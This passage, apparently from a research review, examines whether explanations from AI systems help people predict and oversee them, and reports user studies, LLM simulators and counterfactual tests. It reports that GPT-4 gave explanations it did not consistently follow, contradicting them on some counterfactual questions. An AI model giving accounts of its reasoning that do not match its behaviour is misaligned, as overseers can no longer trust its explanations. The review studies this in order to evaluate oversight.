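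Another weakness of the proxy task was that participants could have scored higher by ignoring the explanations. They could see the true fat content, and the AI was right on 75% of the meals, so always predicting that the AI would be right would have scored 75%, well above the 64% that people achieved. A test on which people do worse than this shortcut is probably poor at separating good explanations from bad ones. Forward simulation with more practice, or without the true answer on the screen, might have detected a difference.

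Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and reported the same pattern of significant results. This makes it less likely that the gap was due to chance, but it can't show whether the pattern holds for other tasks or other explanations.

### The attention argument

An explanation can help people catch errors without helping them predict the AI. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to attention, which is optional in a real decision but required in a proxy task. People avoid mental effort when they can, so in a real decision they may glance at the recommendation and accept it.

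Their data fit this account in one respect. Participants in the proxy task rated the rules as slightly more demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale), and 61% said that the AI with rules took more thought. People may prefer the easier explanation when they have to do the work themselves, but skip the harder one and follow the AI when they don't, which would explain why they accepted more of its errors when it gave rules. The researchers add that people might have seen the more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI.

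A think-aloud study gave Buçinca and colleagues further, unplanned support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real task in person while saying what they were thinking. The researchers expected the same opinions as in the online version of that task, but 8 of the 11 preferred examples and 9 said they trusted them more, as in the proxy task. If only 37% of such people preferred examples, as in the online experiment, about 2% of samples of 11 would include 8 or more who did. The researchers suspect that talking through each decision made people attend to the explanations, much as a proxy task does. But graduate students in a laboratory differ from online workers in other ways, and no comparison group did the task silently in the same laboratory.

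The think-aloud sessions also complicate the main result. Many participants said examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they had examples. Some didn't notice that the main photograph differed from the other four, and some thought it was similar enough.

Partly by accident, Spillner and colleagues measured attention, which neither of the other online experiments did. They asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. In the second round of data collection, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's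 explanation. They also spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed.

The 87% probably overstates how little people read. The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. They also put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer and people had little reason to read on. Skimming didn't obviously hurt accuracy, either. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, against 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people linger over hard cases. The study supports the premise that people withhold attention from explanations when they are free to. But it had no proxy task, so it can't show that this is why proxy and real results differ.

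### Transparent models and large mistakes

Paying attention to the AI can also leave people with less attention for the case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found signs of this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a pricing model.

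Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. Only the presentation varied. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight, and its formula was either visible (transparent) or hidden (a black box). The transparent two-feature model, for example, showed that it computed

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first two experiments, participants practised on ten apartments and then did a proxy task and a real task on each of twelve more. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. This produced two measures:

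simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate of the price|

The last two apartments were included because the model priced them badly. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula put it at $1,190,000. The other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula priced at $1,516,000. For these two, a large deviation from the model's prediction was a good sign, since it meant the participant had corrected the model's mistake.

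People were much better at predicting the output of the transparent two-feature model than that of the other three versions. Yet the estimates of those with a transparent model stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment. The table converts the reported test statistics into standard deviations, using the spread of participants' average errors for the simulation figures.

| Experiment | Advantage in predicting the transparent two-feature model | Shortfall in correcting the three-bathroom error with a transparent model |
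|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2: prices scaled down tenfold | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3: own estimate before seeing the model | Not measured | 0.0 |
| 4: no warning | Not measured | 0.4 |
| 4: warning about the unusual layout | Not measured | 0.0 |

The gain on the proxy was large, and the harm was much smaller. In the first experiment, people with a transparent model ended up about $37,000 closer to a prediction of roughly $1.5 million. On the two-bathroom apartment, transparency did not significantly change how far people deviated from the model, though people with the transparent model estimated the price less accurately.

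Still, the two measures pointed in opposite directions, a stronger disagreement than the food experiments found. A designer who chose among the four versions by simulation error would have picked the transparent two-feature model, and users would have corrected its worst mistake less well. The evidence for this specific comparison comes partly from the fourth experiment, which used only two-feature models and found the harm again, because the first two experiments averaged the harm over both sizes of transparent model.

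On the ten ordinary apartments, people with the black-box eight-feature model stayed as close to its predictions as people with the transparent two-feature model did. The black-box group departed from the model more only where it was badly wrong, so general suspicion of black boxes doesn't explain the result. In signal detection terms, the groups seem to differ in sensitivity rather than response bias.

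Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two causes. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, people's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. People who understood the formula had guessed a figure near $1.5 million. People with a black box tended to guess lower because they wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, and this lower guess was a better starting point for their price estimate. In this case, accurately predicting the AI may have made oversight worse.

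The other possible cause was information overload. A screen full of coefficients might keep people from noticing that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The later experiments favour this explanation. When people estimated every price before seeing the model, the harm disappeared. In the fourth experiment, people didn't have to predict the model's output, so they had no such guess to anchor on, yet the harm came back. A message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed it.

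The apartment experiments qualify the attention argument. Buçinca and colleagues worry that people will ignore the AI's explanation in real work, but in these experiments the problem seems to have been that the explanation distracted people from the apartment. An overseer needs to attend to both the explanation and the case being decided, but forward simulation rewards her only for attending to the AI.

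A researcher who used forward simulation to discard the worst of the four designs would have made the right choice. The transparent eight-feature model was the hardest to predict, and people who used it also made the largest pricing errors on ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis, but they found the pattern in both experiments that measured simulation.

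### Newer experiments with both measures

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, gave both kinds of task to the same 274 people, who were online workers and university participants. In the first part, participants identified the bird species in 12 photographs, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right on 7 of them, and could then change their answers. One group saw no explanations. The other groups saw highlights on the parts of the image that influenced the AI's suggestion, two similar images from its training data, or both. In the second part, participants used the explanations to predict the AI's suggestions for four new photographs.

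The main measure of resistance to bad advice was how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. They did so 89% of the time without explanations, 84% with highlights, 79% with examples and 73% with both. Combined, the two groups with examples did significantly worse than the group with no explanations. But when people started out wrong and the AI was right, those with examples switched to its answer more often than those with highlights alone. Final accuracy was between 63% and 67% in every group.

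On the proxy task, whether examples or highlights worked better depended on the test item. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was of high quality, people shown examples predicted the AI's suggestion 34 percentage points more accurately than people shown highlights. When the AI was right and the explanation was of low quality, they were 29 points less accurate. Each combination of AI correctness and explanation quality had only one photograph, so one unusual bird could have produced either result.

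Participants predicted the AI's errors better with examples than with highlights, but resisted those errors less well with examples than with no explanation. Because the comparison groups differ, these results don't show that examples made errors easier to predict but harder to resist. The difference in resistance between examples and highlights was not significant. The proxy may also have been too easy in the cases where examples did well. A high-quality example explanation showed two birds of the species the AI had suggested, so participants could work out the answer by recognising the birds. Casolin and colleagues question whether their test measured understanding, since people could tell what the AI was predicting without knowing why.

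Their results also show that the food experiments are weak evidence about examples in general. In the food experiments, people rejected more wrong recommendations with examples than with rules, but with birds, people rejected fewer with examples than with no explanation.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, report another case in which prediction scores stayed about the same while decisions changed. They had 236 online workers estimate Dutch house prices with an AI. Some participants saw *counterfactual explanations*, which describe how a house would have to differ for the AI to give it a different price. A point counterfactual explanation gives a single value for each feature, such as a living area of 90 square metres, and an interval one gives a range, such as 85 to 95. Other groups saw feature attributions or no explanation.

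Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses while seeing the AI's prediction and its explanation, if they were given one. Those with interval explanations came significantly closer to the true price than those with no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations. For the next 20 houses, participants saw neither the prediction nor an explanation, and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate. Finally, participants chose whether to let the AI set the price or set it themselves. The group with interval explanations chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when participants could see all the features of the house.

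This is fairly weak evidence against the proxy. The benefit of intervals was small, and the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. The two measures also came from different situations, since people could see the explanation when they made the first estimates but had to rely on memory for the predictions. The benefit also might not have come from catching errors. People tended to be less accurate than the AI when they set prices themselves, so an explanation that only moved them closer to the AI's prediction would have improved their estimates. Röber and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the extra reliance was warranted, because they did not vary the AI's accuracy.

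### Stated trust and performance

Researchers often ask people whether they trust an AI or find its explanations helpful. In the food experiments, the answers would have been a poor guide to how well people caught the AI's errors. During the real task, 65% of people said they trusted the AI with rules more than the one with examples, and 68% found it more helpful, although they accepted more of its errors. Overall accuracy was about the same with rules as with examples, which makes their preference less unreasonable. People's impressions may reflect how well the AI helps them on ordinary cases, which outnumber its errors.

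People's stated confidence in a model can also differ from how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, participants reported more confidence in the transparent two-feature model than in the black-box eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. With scaled-down prices, the difference in confidence was no longer significant, and people again followed both equally closely.

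*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested different styles of explanation for forecasts about business processes. Counterfactual explanations improved task performance but scored worse on satisfaction and simplicity. None of the styles significantly changed people's confidence in their decisions.

Measuring trust by how often people follow an AI avoids the problems of questionnaires, but it doesn't show whether they follow it at the right times. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to be more or less persuasive. The explanations significantly changed how often people followed the AI's predictions, with neutral and mildly persuasive ones raising the rate, but they had no significant effect on accuracy.

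The dropout experiment suggests how this can happen. Among people with no experience of AI, a text explanation was almost as persuasive when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Those who read one switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 73% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. Spillner and colleagues present these rates as exploratory and did not test this subgroup separately.

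### How far the results reach

All four experiments that paired a proxy with a decision used forward simulation as the proxy. Röber and colleagues showed people counterfactual explanations but asked them to predict the AI's output for the unaltered house. The four experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about counterfactual prediction and plan validation. They also can't show whether a separate error-detection test would have predicted the errors people caught while making decisions.

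The decisions in these experiments were more realistic than the proxy tasks, but still artificial. Participants were not going to eat the meals or buy the apartments, and they lost a small bonus at most if they let an error through. Most were online workers or students. Buçinca and colleagues argue that judging food suits a general audience, so ordinary people count as its intended users. A loan officer knows more and has more at stake than these participants, which could make her read explanations more carefully, though she may also be busier. Studies with professional fraud analysts come closer to such conditions.

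The AI systems were also simple. One was simulated, the apartment model was a short formula, and the others classified birds or priced houses. Each output was a single word or number, which a participant could compare with a photograph or a list of features in a few seconds. Checking a long report or a computer program takes far more work, and a person may have to understand how the AI produced it to know where to look for errors.

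The measures of error-catching also rest on only six wrong recommendations in the food task, five in the bird task, and one or two trap apartments. The AI was wrong on 25% of the meals and 42% of the birds, so participants had many chances to learn that it was unreliable. An overseer whose AI fails once in a hundred cases may become less watchful, and an explanation's effect on attention could then matter more than it did here.

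The experiments also covered few aids. The apartment experiments had 3,800 participants but compared only four presentations of one pricing formula, and only the first two experiments measured both simulation and correction. The apartment, bird and house-price experiments collected both kinds of score from the same people, so their data could help to show whether people who predict an AI well also oversee it well. The published analyses compare groups, so they don't answer that question.

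## Forward simulation with human and with AI participants

In the food experiments, participants would have predicted the AI better by ignoring its explanations and assuming that it was always right. A score that people can improve this way is poor evidence that they understand the AI. Much of the research on forward simulation has therefore gone into designing tests that people can do well on only if they understand the AI. The two human studies that shaped these tests did not measure oversight outcomes, because participants only predicted an AI's answers and never had to accept or correct them.

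### How the design affects the score

Later studies followed the design that Hase and Bansal used in 2020. In the loan-screening example, a participant would first study 16 applications, which also come with the correct decisions, and then predict the AI's recommendations on a set of new applications. She would then see explanations for the 16 and predict the recommendations on the same new applications again. She can't look back at the 16 while she predicts. The table shows how four choices in this design could change the result, assuming that the recommendations are yes/no and guessing is right 50% of the time.

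| Design choice | Example participant | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide explanations during the test | Has learned nothing, but can read the AI's answer off the explanation | 100% | 50% |
| Use equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers | Knows lending perfectly and nothing about the AI, which is right 90% of the time | 90% | 50% |
| Require a prediction for every case | Has a rule that covers 10 of 32 cases, gets 9 of those right, and would skip the rest | 90% | 63% |
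| Subtract the baseline | Gets 68% right after the explanations and 60% before them | 68% | A gain of 8 points |

Baseline accuracy can be high even when researchers tell people not to use their own judgment. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants saw 20 reviews with a model's predictions and then predicted its output on 10 more. Researchers told them several times to imitate the model and not to apply their own criteria. Participants were quite accurate before they saw any explanation, so explanations could not improve their accuracy much.

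Hase and Bansal wrote that any improvement between the two rounds must come from the explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, disagreed, because participants always did the round without explanations first and could improve through practice. Suppose a second group studied the 16 applications twice without explanations and its score rose from 60% to 65%. Then only 3 of the 8 points in the table would be due to the explanations. Colin and colleagues put each participant in only one condition and compared the groups. This removes the practice effect but takes more people, because some groups will by chance include people who are better at predicting.

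They also stopped showing the correct answers in the learning phase, arguing that these serve no purpose in a prediction test and can bias participants. This change made the test of prediction cleaner but probably moved the proxy further from oversight. An overseer benefits from knowing where an AI tends to go wrong, which she can only learn by comparing its answers with the truth. A participant who never sees the correct answers has to supply them from her own knowledge.

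### Which explanations helped people predict

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten came back for a second test with a different task and explanation. After exclusions, the study had 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. About half the predictions came from the forward test and the rest from a counterfactual one. One AI judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and another judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

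The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed the most influential features with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule that nearly guaranteed the AI's answer.
- A prototype explanation showed a similar case that the AI had learned from.
- A decision-boundary explanation changed the input step by step until the AI's answer flipped.
- A composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, students averaged about 70% before seeing explanations. The change with explanations ranged from −2.6 points (prototype) to +5.7 points (LIME), and none of the changes was statistically significant. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

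LIME produced the clearest benefit, raising accuracy on the income task by 11 points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20). That figure pools the forward and counterfactual tests, so it doesn't isolate the effect on forward simulation. It is also the best result from ten combinations of task and explanation. If no explanation had any effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would still show a result this strong or stronger about 13% of the time.

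Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the AI "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no clear relationship between these ratings and accuracy in the counterfactual test. On film reviews, the interval for the change in accuracy associated with raising a rating from 4 to 5 was −2.9 to +5.2 points, and the interval for the income task was almost the same. Students gave the composite one of the highest ratings on both tasks, though it did not clearly help them predict. A weak relationship is still possible, but these results don't support the common practice of evaluating explanations only by asking people whether they are good.

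Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study with 1,150 online workers. About 720 passed the screening, which left roughly 30 in each group. The AIs classified photographs, and the explanations were heat maps showing which parts of each image mattered most to the AI's answer. Participants studied five images, predicted the AI's answers on seven new ones, and repeated this twice with fresh examples. The five most recent examples stayed on the screen during each test, because some of Hase and Bansal's students had struggled to remember what they had learned.

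Colin and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, an AI used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, an AI sorted leaves into two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart. In the third, an AI tried to tell kit foxes from red foxes and was wrong on half of the images shown. They tested six kinds of heat map, and the table gives average accuracy over the three sessions for three of those kinds.

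| What participants studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Heat map unrelated to the AI | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Three of the six methods significantly improved predictions on the dogs, three did so on the leaves, and none did on the foxes. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on both the dogs and the leaves. Saliency was one of the two least helpful methods for the dogs but among the best for the leaves. A researcher who chose an explanation method based on one prediction task could therefore have chosen badly for another, and whether the choice would improve oversight is a further question.

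Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which part of an image an AI relies on, but not which features it uses there. Knowing that an AI relies on the background is enough to predict how it will classify a husky in the snow, but knowing that it relies on a fox's ears doesn't help if the two species it is distinguishing have similar ears. Across the three tasks, explanations helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar. This fits their account, but with only three tasks, other differences between them could also explain the result.

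In the fox task, participants predicted the AI's answer without being told which kind of fox was in the picture. They could correctly predict "red fox" without knowing whether the AI was right, so the task was further from oversight than its intended purpose, "understanding failure cases", suggests. Failure on this task shows that the heat maps didn't help participants anticipate the AI's answers, but the maps might still have helped a fox expert correct them.

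Colin and colleagues call their score *Utility*, defined for a given amount of training as

Utility = prediction accuracy with explanations / prediction accuracy without explanations

They then combine the values from the three sessions. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on the dogs, for example. The name "utility" is easy to misread because Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses it for whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions. Colin and colleagues did not test that. Dividing by the accuracy of people who saw no explanation also makes tasks hard to compare. That accuracy was 75% on the leaves, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33 there.

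Their study's main methodological advance was the unrelated heat map, which served as a placebo. If people did better merely because an explanation made them pay attention, the placebo should have helped too. It made little difference to scores on the leaf task, and people who saw it scored slightly lower than the baseline on the other two tasks. The study did not ask participants whether they trusted the AI, so it adds nothing to the evidence on ratings.

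A placebo can also reveal a shortcut that lets participants answer correctly without a meaningful explanation. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 online workers which of two pricing models for Airbnb listings would be more accurate. On one version of the data, participants who saw random numbers in place of an explanation chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw the actual weights of a simple model. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants without useful information chose the model with the smaller error on the example shown, which was the right choice in 6 of the 10 comparisons. Without the placebo, a meaningful explanation would have looked mildly helpful if participants who saw it had scored 60%.

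### Language models in place of participants

Human tests are slow, and their cost grows with each explanation compared. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task costs about $50. Researchers have therefore begun to give the prediction test to language models, called *simulators* in this role. Some studies, including *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), use both people and language models.

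In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 versions of the test with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They studied *concept-based explanations*, which group an AI's internal calculations into concepts and describe each in words. For an AI that sorts biographies by occupation, an explanation might show that a concept described by "dentistry" and "teeth" counts in favour of "dentist".

In each version, the simulator read a description of the task and predicted the AI's answers on 20 new texts. In many versions, it first studied explanations of the AI, 20 other texts with the AI's answers, or both. The AI was right on half of the 40 texts. As in the human studies, the simulator saw no explanations for the new texts.

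Poché and colleagues used the scores to rank methods of extracting concepts. Non-negative matrix factorization came first with all three simulators, and two other methods did worse than giving no explanation at all. But agreement among language models doesn't show that people would agree with them. *ConSim* cites earlier work in which simulated and human results tended to correlate, but says there is "no actual proof" that its ranking would match one from human participants.

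The simulators also may not have been using the explanations. When the answer options had their real names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly improved its predictions.

### Two shortcuts

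In 2026, Poché and colleagues replicated the experiments with newer simulators and extended them to feature attributions and written rationales. They found broadly the same ranking of methods, but also that simulators could score well in two ways that had little to do with understanding the AI.

The first shortcut is to do the AI's task. In one version of the test, simulators received only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, with no explanations or examples of the AI's behaviour. They still scored above 70% on several datasets. The AI was right on half of the texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%.

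To score above 70%, the simulators must have made many of the same mistakes as the AI. They could do this without knowing anything about the AI. For example, a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's might mislead both. Sharing the AI's mistakes therefore raises a simulator's score even on a balanced test set, where knowing the correct answers doesn't help. Human participants could benefit in the same way if the AI's mistakes are ones people tend to make.

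On IMDB film reviews, the simulators rarely shared the AI's mistakes. Given only the task and the answer options, they matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time but agreed with the AI between 45% and 53% of the time. Someone who knew the true sentiment but nothing about the AI would agree with it about as often.

Subtracting a baseline should correct for this problem. After the subtraction, concept explanations typically added one to three points for three of the four simulators, while attributions and rationales added less or nothing. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with every kind of explanation. The small gains could mean that the explanations contained little useful information, or that the simulators didn't use it.

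Poché and colleagues favour the second reading, at least where the task is easy. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept most relevant to dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another used "scholarship", "professor" and "faculty". The simulator's average score was 71% with each method. Explicitly telling it to imitate another classifier, even where it disagreed, generally lowered its scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator found it harder to get the answer without them. These results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations, and Poché and colleagues don't claim they do.

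Hiding the answer names blocks the first shortcut but creates the second. If the options are "Class_0" and "Class_1", a simulator can't classify a biography until it works out what the labels mean. An explanation that links "Class_0" to surgeons reveals this, and the simulator can then go back to classifying the texts itself.

To show how much this matters, Poché and colleagues built an explanation that gave only the name of the class. It identified "Class_0" as "surgeon" but didn't describe how the AI recognises surgeons. When the class names were hidden, this explanation scored 14 points higher than no explanation and 2 points higher than the best genuine concept method. When the names were visible, its advantage over no explanation fell to 0.2 points, which was not significant.

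This also casts doubt on the original ranking, because the methods differed most clearly when the names were hidden. A method that describes a concept as "teeth" may have done well because the word identifies the class. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, since related words can also reveal the class.

The replication used small simulators, with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning before they answered. A more capable model might make better use of explanations, but it might also be better at the underlying task, which would make it more likely to take the first shortcut. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators and more examples of the AI's errors, choosing tasks that a simulator can't already solve, and adding their class-name explanation as a check for leaks.

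### Simpler models of the user

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) used trained algorithms, rather than language models, as simulated participants. It trained one for each of three uses of explanations and checked whether it did well with the same explanations as people did. For forward simulation, the human results came from Hase and Bansal. Their forward test showed little difference between explanations, so matching its results is only weak evidence that a simulator works.

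In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) gave their simulated user human limits. The user was a *decision tree*, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions, in this case at most two. It learned from ten examples and rounded numbers to one significant figure. A second version considered only the two features with the largest weights, to imitate someone short of time. Nofshin and colleagues argue that language models carry hidden assumptions about users, for instance that users can remember and apply a complicated explanation.

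They used the decision tree to compare four kinds of feature attribution on three tasks, including forward simulation, and then tested the most promising combinations on people. Participants in the forward-simulation task diagnosed imaginary aliens as healthy or sick, with the explanation presented as advice from an "alien researcher". The invented setting kept participants from relying on what they already knew, and so prevented the first of the language models' shortcuts.

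Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving about 10 in each group. The study confirmed 7 of the 17 differences between explanations that the decision tree had predicted, and found no significant differences in the opposite direction. None of the five differences predicted for forward simulation under time pressure was significant. Among the better-scoring half of each group, 13 of the 17 predicted differences were confirmed.

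The higher figure is less impressive than it looks. Nofshin and colleagues analysed the top half after noticing that participants seemed to fall into two clusters. Keeping only the top scorers in each group also reduces variation within groups, which makes differences between groups easier to detect. And they had favoured test questions on which the decision tree succeeded when given its best explanation and failed when given the others, which made for an easier test than questions chosen at random.

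Participants could also see the explanation for each test case, unlike in the studies by Hase and Bansal and by Colin and colleagues, so they could work out an answer by combining the alien's measurements with the displayed weights. Their scores therefore reflect how well they could use an explanation while looking at it, which is a different skill from predicting an AI's behavior after studying it.

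The evidence for using the decision tree as a screening method has another gap. Nofshin and colleagues tested people only on combinations for which the tree predicted a difference, so they can't tell how often it would discard an explanation that people would have found helpful.

### From predicting the AI to overseeing it

When a study has human participants, a balanced test and a placebo, forward simulation seems to measure whether people have learned how an AI behaves. On the husky task, the best heat map raised accuracy by 21 points, while an unrelated one did not raise it. The evidence is much weaker when language models are the participants, because a naming trick can beat every real explanation and it is unclear whether people would produce the same rankings.

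Even a sound measure of how well people predict a model's outputs may be a poor guide to how well they do other tasks. Dinu and colleagues found a hint of this when they varied the number of features listed in an explanation from 1 to 19 and saw no detectable effect on how well people picked the more accurate model. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, people predicted a transparent two-feature model much better than an eight-feature one. Both studies used online workers and housing prices, and the difference in results led Dinu and colleagues to question whether being able to simulate a model is a good proxy for understanding it. The comparison is loose, since they changed the length of the explanation rather than the model and didn't ask people to predict outputs.

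Using a language model in place of human participants adds an assumption. Studies with people already assume that explanations which help people predict an AI also help them correct it. Studies with a language model must also assume that explanations which help the model predict the AI help people predict it. Suppose that, across many explanations, the model's gains in prediction have a correlation of 0.7 with people's gains in prediction, and people's gains in prediction have a correlation of 0.7 with gains in oversight. Either would be a strong result. If the model's gains are related to oversight only through people's predictions, their correlation with gains in oversight would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. They would then account for about a quarter of the variation in how much explanations improve oversight.

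## Counterfactual prediction from explanations and reasoning traces

Asking about a changed case avoids one problem with forward simulation, that an explanation can reveal the AI's answer to the input it describes. Suppose the loan AI rejects a nurse and explains that her pay varies from month to month. Anyone who reads this can "predict" the rejection. But to predict the recommendation for a builder with equally irregular pay, or for the same nurse with a steady salary, a participant has to work out the AI's rule and apply it to a case the explanation doesn't mention.

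Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give an example in which the explanation points to the wrong answer. (This is a different group from Chen, Feng and colleagues, who sorted measures by the knowledge they test.)

1. The researchers asked GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich made with bacon, in Casablanca.
2. GPT-4 answered yes. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork.
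3. The changed question was whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. A reader who trusts the explanation will predict another yes.
4. GPT-4 answered no.

Someone checking only the first answer would have had no reason to object, since the explanation is coherent and the answer matches the dataset's. Only the changed question showed that GPT-4 did not consistently apply the reason it gave.

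Participants can take another shortcut on changed cases by predicting that the AI will repeat its original answer. This works well if few of the changes affect the answer, so the choice of changes matters a lot.

### Precision and generality

To score an explanation, Chen, Zhong and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions. Annotators then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. They could fill gaps with common sense. For example, an explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks implies that pigs can. The researchers dropped the questions for which the explanation implied nothing and computed two measures from the rest:

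precision = questions the AI answers as its explanation implies / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions, and the AI gives the implied answer to five of those six, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%. Its generality is low if all six questions are about pork in Casablanca and high if they cover many foods and countries.

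Precision doesn't measure simulation gain, because it involves no comparison with people who haven't seen the explanation. It also excludes every question the explanation doesn't address, so an explanation could have perfect precision while covering very few of the cases an overseer will meet. Generality is meant to reveal such narrow coverage, and it was almost uncorrelated with precision.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require general knowledge and several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore contradicted its own explanation on 16% to 19% of the counterfactual questions that the explanation implied an answer to. Reasoning written before the answer was not clearly more precise than justifications written after it.

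Chen, Zhong and colleagues also had people rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. Across four explanations of the same question, plausibility and precision correlated at about 0.02 or less. Two people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.39, so disagreement between raters can't fully explain the lack of correlation between plausibility and precision. They concluded that training AI systems to give explanations people approve of might not make them more precise.

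That result concerns two models that newer ones have long since replaced. It is also less conclusive than the figure suggests. Each explanation had about six usable questions, so if its true precision was 80%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 16 points, and noise this large could hide a modest correlation. Still, the result agrees with what Hase and Bansal found when students rated explanations of simpler models.

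### People and AI judges on the same questions

Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth compared human and AI predictors in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). They recruited 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. In the first phase, participants saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Their instructions were to predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

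Hong and Roth made the follow-up questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote one set, and the other four came from specific kinds of edit. The table shows how often people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly, based on 100 questions from each set.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
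| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Adds an "if" clause meant to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
| Adds a supporting fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces the key term with a synonym or broader term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes the strength of a word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All kinds | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was 2 percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Practice could also have produced it, because everyone did the phase without explanations first.

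Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may also come from seeing the task a second time. But if explanations make people much more confident that they can predict an AI while barely improving their predictions, an overseer who reads the explanations might check too few cases.

The kind of follow-up question made a much bigger difference than the explanation did. Across the full question sets, the AI systems changed their answers on 35% of the questions with an added fact and 53% of those with a reversing "if" clause. A participant who always predicted that the AI would keep its original answer would therefore be right about 65% of the time on the first kind and 47% on the second. A researcher could make the same participants look good or bad at understanding an AI by choosing different kinds of follow-up questions.

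Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. Participants struggled when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't addressed. One participant abandoned a correct prediction about police officers because an explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs.

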